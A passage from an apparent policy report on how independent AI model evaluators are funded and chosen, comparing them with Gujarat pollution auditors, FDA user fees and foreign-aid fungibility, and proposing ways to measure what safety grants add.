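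The treated plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking the limits, so the programme succeeded by the usual measures of a regulator's activity. But compliance rose by only four percentage points, which could have been chance, and average pollution didn't fall significantly. The Board didn't find more extreme polluters (plants at five times the limit or more) or impose more of its costly penalties.

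The likely explanation is that the Board's officials already have a fair idea of which plants are worst, from past readings and public complaints, and concentrate on those plants when they choose where to go. The random visits mostly found smaller violations, which the Board rarely punished severely. In the 2014 paper, the average inspection in the treated group led to about $1,340 of equipment costs and penalties for the plant, compared with $2,650 in the control group.

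The final version of the study, published in *Econometrica* in 2018, estimates that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. Half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The threefold figure comes from a model of how the regulator picks plants and how plants respond, so it is less certain than the effects the researchers measured directly.

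Randomly assigning auditors to plants helped in the audit experiment because plants could no longer choose someone lenient. The inspection experiment instead used random selection to choose which plants to check, which did not help because it made no use of what the officials knew.

For AI, this suggests that a developer shouldn't choose its evaluator, but the evaluator should choose what to examine. OpenAI's embedded assessments are closer to the opposite, since OpenAI picked the four assessors and agreed on the subject with each of them. An agreed subject may be worse than a random one, because the developer can steer an assessor away from the developer's weakest area.

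### Drug companies' fees at the FDA

Companies can also pay a regulator directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, it has charged companies to review their applications. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines, such as deciding 90% of standard applications within 12 months. The law also let the agency collect the fees only if Congress kept its ordinary funding above a set level, so that the fees would add to public money instead of replacing it.

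The fees paid for roughly 600 extra staff in the first five years. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, a 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when it had more staff, and that it made little difference whether industry fees or taxes paid for the staff. Congress could therefore have achieved most of the same speed by funding the staff from the ordinary budget. However, the study measured the speed of reviews, not the quality of the decisions.

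Evidence on safety is less reassuring. The General Accounting Office found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from about 3.1% before the law to 3.5% after it. *The Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (Frank and colleagues, 2014) followed drugs for up to 16 years and found that about 27% of those approved after the law were later withdrawn or received the FDA's most serious warning, compared with 21% of those approved before it. Doctors and regulators may have become better at spotting harm, so the fees are not necessarily the cause.

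Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) offer a more specific explanation in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines attached to the fees caused the harm, not the payments themselves. Anyone designing a similar fee for AI should examine its conditions as closely as its amount.

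A drug company pays the fee whatever the FDA decides, and it can't take its application to a friendlier agency. This makes the arrangement more like Gujarat's central pool than like a factory hiring its own auditor. But the law authorizing the fee has to be renewed every five years, and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal. The industry has a strong position in those talks because fees now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

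### Evaluators' rules on money

AI evaluators have no common rule on who may pay them. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" and asked what business model would support evaluators (*AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to their funders. Developers had run 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and in some cases they received money from the developers whose models they helped to test.

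METR has the strictest policy of the well-known evaluators, since it refuses money from AI companies and from frontier developers' employees. If it can't remove a conflict of interest, it commits to disclosing the conflict in the affected assessment.

METR accepts free computing credits, and several developers gave it continuing free access even for research that wasn't part of any evaluation, according to Barnes. These credits are worth money, and a developer could stop supplying them. Donors could reduce this dependence by paying the normal price for released models, but they can't buy access to unreleased ones.

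In Gujarat, the new system changed who chose the auditor, who paid, whether anyone checked the work and whether auditors earned more for accuracy. METR's policy of refusing fees addresses only payment. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them, which experts raised as a concern in a Reuters story carried by CNA. Refusing fees is a useful safeguard, but the Gujarat results don't show that it would be enough on its own.

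Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, and it wants evaluation to grow into an ordinary industry. It refuses work where the pay depends on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company. This last rule matters because many evaluators used to work for developers. METR's staff, for example, include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

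A fixed fee removes the crudest incentive, but the evaluator may still want the client to come back. Research on credit ratings suggests this matters. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of ratings given to the same companies by an agency the companies paid and an agency investors paid. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Apollo may well resist this pressure, since its business depends on its reputation for finding problems. But the Gujarat auditors also had reputations and could lose their licences, and they still invented readings.

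Much larger sums are now coming from industry. Anthropic has hired Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as an embedded evaluator to test its models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, several times what METR spends. Anthropic admits there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

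Anthropic's standard is that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it examines and not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture as a whole could easily meet that test, because its annual revenue is around $70 billion. Faculty is far smaller, and its staff might worry more about losing the contract. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has reasons apart from the evaluation fee to stay on good terms with developers.

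A developer can influence an evaluator it doesn't pay, because an unpaid evaluator can still sign a contract that limits what it can publish. According to the Reuters story in The Indian Express, some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and the companies discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams at work.

### Donors who own Anthropic shares

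An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still face questions about how its donors became rich. Two days after Dario Amodei proposed METR as an embedded evaluator, the writer Kevin Bass accused it of depending on Anthropic's success. In a post on X, Bass (2026) claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and was by far the largest funder of the organisations around METR. He concluded that "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. The post drew nearly five million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

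The shareholding is real, though its exact size isn't public. Protos cites reports in Forbes that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, and that the stake could be as much as 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake was worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation and would be worth $12 billion at the November valuation of $1.5 trillion, ignoring sales and dilution. Good Ventures reported total assets of $10.1 billion in its latest available tax filing, so the Anthropic shares could now be worth more than everything else it owns.

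The link from those shares to METR is much weaker than Bass suggests. METR's list of supporters, which is incomplete, doesn't include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, which recommends most of Good Ventures' grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article critical of evaluators' funding, reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and that METR has since deliberately found other donors.

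Another connection, between METR and an Anthropic investor, gets less attention. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants to it. Jaan Tallinn, who backs that fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR's rule excludes employees of developers but not investors in them.

Moskovitz replied that the foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, added that the shares didn't go to his organisation. These replies address personal gain, but a foundation can also have an interest in a share price. If Anthropic's shares fell by half, Good Ventures could lose several billion dollars that it might otherwise give away. People who care about its causes could reasonably worry about that even if they don't profit personally.

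Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that he had influenced Coefficient's grants since joining Anthropic.

METR's record is the best evidence against the charge. It called one of Anthropic's arguments about risk far from adequate, and it said the company had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An evaluator trying to protect the share price would have been very unlikely to publish either criticism in the weeks around a stock market listing.

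Bass could answer that alarming reports help the same donors, because he also accuses them of paying for stories about AI doom to encourage regulation that suits Anthropic. But then any METR report, mild or harsh, would count as proof of the donors' influence. A better test would be for a group with unrelated donors to repeat some of METR's work at several developers and check whether METR is systematically gentler on Anthropic.

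Tallinn's money raises a similar issue at SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores developers on how they manage risk. He is its main funder, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, and Anthropic regularly comes first, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Yet SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5. The scores look honest, but SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest, which makes it harder for outsiders to be sure.

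*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a broader and more persuasive criticism. It examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which has called for developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Many of the members relied on effective altruism funding in their early years, and the same people hold roles at several organizations. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

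Evaluators' shared backgrounds matter even if nobody is trying to protect a share price. Suppose two evaluators each miss one serious flaw in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only one flaw in 25. If they trained together and look for the same things, that could rise to almost one in five, and the second evaluation would add little.

### Levies, assigned evaluators and gifts

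The main ways of paying for AI evaluation each have a different weakness.

| Scheme | Independence | Expertise | Steady income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires and pays | Weak, because the evaluator wants repeat business | Can match commercial salaries | Lasts while the client is satisfied |
| Donors pay | No client to please, but the developer controls access and donors may own its shares | Free to study what clients wouldn't pay for | Depends on a few donors and on share prices |
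| A compulsory levy pays, and the developer chooses | The developer can't withhold the fee but can pick someone lenient | Can match commercial salaries if the levy is large enough | Good, if the law fixes the levy |
| A compulsory levy pays, and a public body assigns | Strongest, unless politicians control the public body | Few groups are qualified, and each needs time to learn the company's systems | Good, if the law fixes the levy |

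Donations can vary greatly from year to year. Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The fall probably looks worse than it was, because charities often record a multi-year grant as income in its first year. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and drew on its savings. It has since received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as The Next Web reported in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

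Future giving may be larger but no steadier. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. An evaluator that depended on that money would lose funding if AI shares crashed, when developers would also be under pressure to cut safety spending. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum essay from March 2026, warns that, in the years in between, the staff of an AI company could become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee it.

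A levy could raise a lot of money at a very low rate. A 0.1% charge on Anthropic's revenue, at the $65 billion a year it was heading for in August, would raise $65 million, almost as much as METR raised in its best six months. But collecting money from several companies doesn't by itself make the funding independent of them. The AI Safety Fund already pools developers' money, but the developers' own industry body manages it.

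Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect, and payment is one of the main differences. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, charges the banks for its work. But it employs and assigns the examiners itself, so a bank can't replace one it finds too strict.

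Assigning AI evaluators this way would be harder than assigning auditors in Gujarat, where more than 30 firms could do the work. Only a few groups can assess a frontier model, and some specialise in biology or deception. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, so a regulator could choose among the qualified groups and rotate them every two or three years. The EU AI Office is the public body closest to being able to do this, because it can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. In the United States, the White House removed the head of the government's testing centre after four days, so letting officials choose the evaluator could make evaluations less independent.

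Donors can copy parts of the Gujarat system without a new law, for example by publishing their gifts and shareholdings. Epoch AI already lists the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, while METR names its supporters but doesn't say how much each one gave.

Donors could also pay a second group, with different funders, to repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests. This would work best for tests with a clear score, such as how often a model breaks into a practice network. Two groups can honestly disagree about whether a risk is low, so a second opinion would be harder to interpret there. The developer would also have to give the second group the same model and level of access, and donors should ask for that before the first evaluation begins.

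## Working out how much a grant changed

Suppose a donor pays a second group to repeat an evaluator's tests, and the developer then fixes a flaw that both groups found. The donor can claim full credit for the fix only if the developer would have left the flaw unfixed without the grant. *Additionality* is the part of a result that would not have happened without the funding. It can be partial. If the developer would have fixed the flaw six months later anyway, the grant added six months of safer use.

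### Where the recipient's own money goes

*Fungibility* is how much of its own money a recipient can shift elsewhere when it receives outside money. Suppose a small developer has $100 million a year and spends $10 million on safety and $90 million on training and selling models. A foundation then gives it $5 million to spend only on safety.

| | Total safety spending | Developer's own money in safety | Everything else |
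|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | $10m | $10m | $90m |
| Grant not fungible | $15m | $10m | $90m |
| Grant half fungible | $12.75m | $7.75m | $92.25m |
| Grant fully fungible | $10.5m | $5.5m | $94.5m |

In each of the last three rows, the developer can show the foundation receipts for $5 million of safety work. In the last row, it treats the grant as ordinary income. It normally spends a tenth of its income on safety, so safety spending rises by $500,000 and the other $4.5 million helps it train and sell models. In general, each dollar of the grant raises safety spending by (1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*, where *f* is the fungible share of the grant and *s* is the share of any extra dollar that the developer would choose to spend on safety.

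A grant to an independent evaluator may replace money someone else would have paid, even if the evaluator only tests models and so can't divert the grant into building them. If a developer would have paid $3 million for a set of tests and a donor pays instead, the amount of testing stays the same and the developer has $3 million more for other things, though the donor's money may have made the testing more independent of the developer. Governments can also save money this way, by cutting a testing body's budget once donors have shown they will make up the difference.

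### What aid studies found

Foreign aid donors have the same problem. Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop point out in *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* (1998) that when aid pays for a project the government would have done anyway, it is really financing something else.

In *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998) used annual data from 1971 to 1990 to estimate how much government spending rose with each extra dollar of aid, after allowing for differences in income, schooling, infant mortality, farming and neighbours' military budgets. Across 38 countries, total spending rose by $0.33, and governments used the rest of the aid to reduce taxes. In a sample of 14 countries with more complete data, spending rose by $0.95.

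For those 14 countries, they could also track cheap loans meant for particular sectors. A dollar lent for transport and communications raised spending there by $0.92, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full dollar. A dollar lent for energy raised energy spending by $0.36, and loans for agriculture didn't measurably raise spending there. They found no sign that governments moved the money to their armies. The results for education and health were much less reliable. One method put the fungible share at about −3 for education and −4 for health, though a share has to lie between 0 and 1.

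Feyzioglu and colleagues weren't certain why transport loans added to transport spending instead of replacing the government's own money, but they suggested two reasons. Lenders often required the government to pay part of the cost, and transport projects are so large that the government has little room to cut its own spending. A safety funder could copy the cost-sharing requirement by asking a developer to match a grant with its own engineers' time.

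Requiring the recipient to keep spending what it spent last year is less useful. Feyzioglu and colleagues point out that governments' revenues change too much from year to year for past budgets to show what they would have spent without aid. This problem is even bigger for AI developers, whose revenue can multiply within a year. A developer could double its safety budget after receiving a grant and still spend less of its own money on safety than it would have otherwise.

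Studies of single countries also disagree. Pack and Pack (1990), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, found that Indonesia largely spent aid as donors intended and didn't collect less tax because of it. In *Foreign Aid and the Question of Fungibility* (1993), they found that the Dominican Republic had shifted aid between purposes against donors' wishes. The Indonesian result is also in dispute, because Sugema and Chowdhury (2005), in *Aid and fiscal behaviour in Indonesia*, found that aid for development projects there also raised the government's routine spending.

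The most detailed evidence comes from a World Bank project to repair 5,000 kilometres of rural roads in Vietnam between 1997 and 2001. *Rural Roads and Local Market Development in Vietnam* (Mu and van de Walle, 2008) uses surveys of 100 communes (small rural districts) that took part and 100 that did not, carried out before the work began and several times afterwards. It estimates what the project added by matching similar communes and comparing how their roads changed.

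Van de Walle and Mu's *Fungibility and the flypaper effect of project aid* reports that the project led to less road repair than intended, but that participating communes also built more new roads, which the project's rules expressly excluded. The researchers found no evidence that local governments had moved money to other communes or other kinds of infrastructure. Economists call this a *flypaper effect* because the money sticks where it lands. The World Bank's *How do we know we get what we pay for?* offers the explanation that a government is made up of competing departments and regions, so it can't move money as easily as a household can.

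### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between governments, but much of it comes from how researchers measure fungibility. An earlier analysis of the Vietnamese roads, *Do Donors Get What They Paid For?* (2005), first compared changes in project and non-project communes with little adjustment, and the aid seemed to have added almost nothing. When it adjusted better for how officials had chosen the communes, it found that only about a third of the aid had displaced other money.

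How much a grant changed also depends on how narrowly the donor defines its purpose. A donor that wanted roads repaired in Vietnam got less than it paid for, but one that wanted better rural transport did fairly well. Similarly, a developer that receives money for biological weapons tests might move its own staff to cybersecurity tests. That would disappoint a biosecurity funder much more than a funder of AI safety in general.

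Researchers can also misjudge a grant's effect when the money never passes through the recipient's accounts. If a donor pays a foreign adviser directly, her salary doesn't appear in the ministry's budget, and a researcher who expects to see it there may wrongly conclude that the ministry cut its own spending. Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, allowed for this in education and health and found that aid displaced less government spending in those sectors than many earlier studies had reported. Technical cooperation, which includes expert advice and training, displaced little or no public spending. This is encouraging for funders who pay for experts at regulators, though it doesn't show that the experts improved anything.

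Aid seems to add most when it pays for something the recipient would not have bought. Gavi, an international vaccine fund, supported countries whose income per person was below about $1,000. *Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2019) compared countries just above and just below that limit. Gavi supplied enough hepatitis B vaccine for roughly 75% of infants, but vaccination rates rose by less than ten percentage points. According to the Center for Global Development, the vaccine had become cheap, at $0.19 a dose, and many countries were buying it without Gavi's help. Gavi's support for the rotavirus vaccine, which cost $5 a dose, did raise coverage. The hepatitis B result applies to countries near the income limit, and poorer ones may have gained more.

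Developers already run some tests to protect their own business, so a funder would probably add more by paying for a test that is expensive or likely to embarrass the developer.

### Whether each extra dollar achieves less

Even when a grant adds fully to a recipient's budget, each extra dollar may achieve less as total funding grows. Aid researchers often test for this by modelling aid's effect on growth as *aA* − *bA*², where *A* is aid as a percentage of the economy. With invented values of 0.2 for *a* and 0.01 for *b*, the first percentage point of aid adds 0.19 points to annual growth and the ninth adds only 0.03. Beyond 10% of the economy, more aid would reduce growth.

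*Counting Chickens When They Hatch* (Clemens, Radelet and colleagues) reanalysed the three most influential studies of aid and growth. It found that increases in aid were followed, on average, by modest increases in growth, and that the effect was smaller where aid was already high. *A Replication of "Counting Chickens When They Hatch"* (Roodman 2015) reproduced these results exactly, but its further tests cast doubt on them. Roodman had already pointed out in *The Anarchy of Numbers* (2004) that falling returns was only one of several competing accounts of aid and growth. Another was that aid works only where economic policies are good. Each account depended on the statistical significance of one term in its equation, which multiplied aid by itself or by another factor such as policy quality. Falling returns are therefore plausible, but a funder can't learn from these studies the level of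 aid at which returns start to fall.

Research grants are a closer comparison. The US Small Business Innovation Research programme gives small firms about $150,000 to test an idea and lets the winners apply for about $1 million more. Howell (2019) studied the US Department of Energy's grants for energy efficiency, renewable energy and fossil energy, and measured innovation by how often later patents cited the firms' patents. The smaller grant raised citations by about 250% from an average of 12, and the larger one doubled them from an average of 20. That is roughly 20 extra citations per $100,000 for the small grants and two for the large ones.

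Part of that gap comes from who applied. Almost 40% of the firms that won the first grant didn't apply for the second, and these were disproportionately firms that already had private investors, according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. But Howell also found that the first grant's effect on patents shrank by about 20% with each earlier award a firm had won. This suggests that a new safety group may gain more from its first grant than an established one does from its tenth. However, a new group may lack the access that makes a finding useful to a developer.

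### A calculation with invented figures

A funder can estimate the chance that a grant leads to lasting change by multiplying the probabilities of each step. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a grant has a 0.8 probability of producing a usable finding, which then has a 0.5 probability of reaching someone with access to the model. That person acts on it with probability 0.4, and the resulting change lasts with probability 0.6. The chance of a lasting change is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096.

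If 30% of such lasting changes would have happened anyway, the chance that a grant produces an additional one is 0.096 × 0.7, or about 0.067. The funder would need about 15 grants for each additional change, which comes to about $7.4 million at $500,000 a grant.

| Step to improve | Starting probability | Chance of an additional lasting change if the step improves by 0.1 | The same chance if the step always succeeds |
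|---|---|---|---|
| Producing a usable finding | 0.8 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Reaching someone with access | 0.5 | 0.081 | 0.134 |
| Getting the developer to act | 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.168 |
| Making the change last | 0.6 | 0.078 | 0.112 |

Raising the chance of action from 0.4 to 0.5 would achieve as much as making the research succeed every time. If the funder doubled its spending by paying a second team to work on the same question, and the two teams succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one usable finding would rise from 0.8 to 0.96. But the chance of an additional lasting change would rise only from 0.067 to 0.081, a gain of about a fifth.

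The weakest step is not always the best one to fund. A donor can easily pay for another researcher but may be unable to buy time in a developer's engineering schedule at any price. The calculation is useful for comparing options whose costs the funder knows, such as a second research team and an employee who follows up old findings.

Multiplying the probabilities can also give the wrong answer, because the steps often depend on one another. For example, half the grants might concern receptive developers, where findings reach the right person with probability 0.8 and that person acts with probability 0.7. At the other developers, the probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, but the true chance of a lasting change is 0.139 rather than 0.096, because findings mostly reach the people most willing to act on them.

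But receptive developers are also more likely to have fixed the problem without the grant. If half of their changes would have happened anyway, the additional chance falls back to about 0.07. A funder should therefore estimate each probability only from the cases that passed the previous step, and estimate separately for each kind of developer what share of changes would not have happened without the grant.

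Averages are also misleading if a few grants have very large effects. A grant with a 1% chance of a change worth 50 ordinary ones has an expected value of 0.5 ordinary changes, about seven times that of the grant in the example. A funder who made 100 such grants would still have a 37% chance of seeing no successes. The funding for ARC Evals' early work on safety frameworks may have been a grant of this kind, since developers across the industry copied the idea. A funder who judged every programme by its success rate would tend to cut these grants first.

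### Comparing winners with near-winners

To replace invented figures with real ones, a funder needs to know what would have happened to the same work without its money. Rejected applicants are a good source of evidence. Successful applicants are usually stronger as a group, but the lowest-ranked applicant to get a grant and the highest-ranked one to miss out may be almost equally good.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) used this idea to study the US energy grants. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office then set the cut-off, so firms couldn't adjust their applications to land just above it. Howell's 2019 analysis used 5,021 ranked applications from 428 competitions, averaging 11 applicants and fewer than two winners each. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), estimated that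 a grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

The money itself, rather than the prestige of winning, seems to have made the difference. In a similar study by Santoleri et al., firms that received only an official "quality stamp" did no better afterwards.

This kind of study would be harder for an AI safety funder. Howell could get the confidential rankings only by becoming an unpaid employee of the energy department, and she measured results with existing patent and census records. No equivalent public record shows whether a developer changed its tests. A researcher would need the funder's rankings and its reason for setting the cut-off where it did. Developers would also have to agree to report what they did with the work of both funded and rejected applicants.

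The small number of grants is an even bigger obstacle. In the invented example, 9.6% of grants led to a lasting change, and about 2.9% would have done so without the money. A study with random assignment would need about 200 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A cut-off study usually needs several times as many, because it also has to separate the effect of the grant from the effect of rank. The Alignment Project had 101 full proposals, which is far too few for either kind of study.

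### Drawing lots among similar applicants

A lottery needs fewer applicants and is easier to interpret. Reviewers would fund the clearly best proposals, reject the clearly weak ones, and draw lots among those they can't separate. Howell's study of US energy grants suggests that funders would lose little by doing this, because a firm's rank within a competition didn't predict how well it did later. Even so, Howell notes that public agencies resist giving out research money at random.

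A small lottery could still show whether funding affects an early step, such as whether teams carry out their projects. Suppose 80% of funded teams do so, compared with 40% of unfunded ones. About 20 teams in each group would be enough to detect that difference, so a programme the size of the Alignment Project could try it. The funder would have to require applicants to agree to later contact, because rejected teams have little reason to answer its emails.

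The funder would also have to record who else paid. When a donor supported health care in certain Vietnamese provinces, the health ministry said it would compensate the other provinces, according to the World Bank. Wagstaff (2008), in *Fungibility and the Impact of Development Assistance*, warns that simply comparing supported and unsupported areas can then misjudge the benefits. Similarly, if another foundation funded every team that lost the lottery, the grant would seem to have achieved nothing, even though the two foundations together had paid for twice as much research.

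A grant lottery would measure what one more grant adds to the work already under way, which is what most funders need to know. Even a large lottery couldn't show whether grants make the industry safer overall. Hundreds of projects might send their findings to the same five developers, and one change at OpenAI could affect the results of many of them. Published findings also help the teams that lost the lottery.

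### Recording recommendations and responses

Evaluators could keep a register of recommendations without changing how anyone awards grants. Each entry would record what the evaluator recommended, how urgent it was, who at the developer received it and when, what the developer decided and why, and whether a later test confirmed the fix. METR's count of OpenAI's responses on gpt-oss covers part of this for one review. With about 100 comparable recommendations, an evaluator could estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share that developers carry out.

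A register can't show by itself that an outside recommendation caused a change. As an inexpensive remedy, the developer could give a neutral party a sealed list of its planned fixes before seeing the evaluator's report. Fixes that appear in both the list and the report would probably have happened anyway. The developer could pad its list with vague plans, so each entry would need a date and a named team.

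An evaluator could also use the register to run a small experiment, choosing at random which of its less urgent recommendations get a follow-up meeting and a retest. If follow-up raised the share of recommendations that developers carry out from 50% to 70%, about 90 recommendations in each group would be enough to detect the increase. Reaching that number would take more than ten reviews the size of the one on gpt-oss, so several evaluators would have to pool their records.

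| Design | Approximate sample | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding cut-off, to measure lasting change | Well over 400 ranked applicants | Ranks, cut-offs and results for winners and losers | The funder's confidential files and developers' records |
| Lottery, to measure whether projects go ahead | 40 applicants | Completed work and other funding | The funder's cooperation and applicants' consent |
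| Lottery, to measure lasting change | 400 applicants | The same, plus changes at developers | The funder, applicants and developers |
| Register of recommendations | 100 recommendations | Dates, decisions, reasons and retests | The evaluator and a contact at each developer |
| Random follow-up | 180 recommendations | The register, plus which entries got follow-up | The same, with permission to retest |

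Developers may refuse to publish details of unfixed weaknesses, but they could let evaluators publish the number of recommendations, the share carried out and the average delay. The EU AI Office could ask for the full entries, since it has already asked developers how they take outside recommendations into account.
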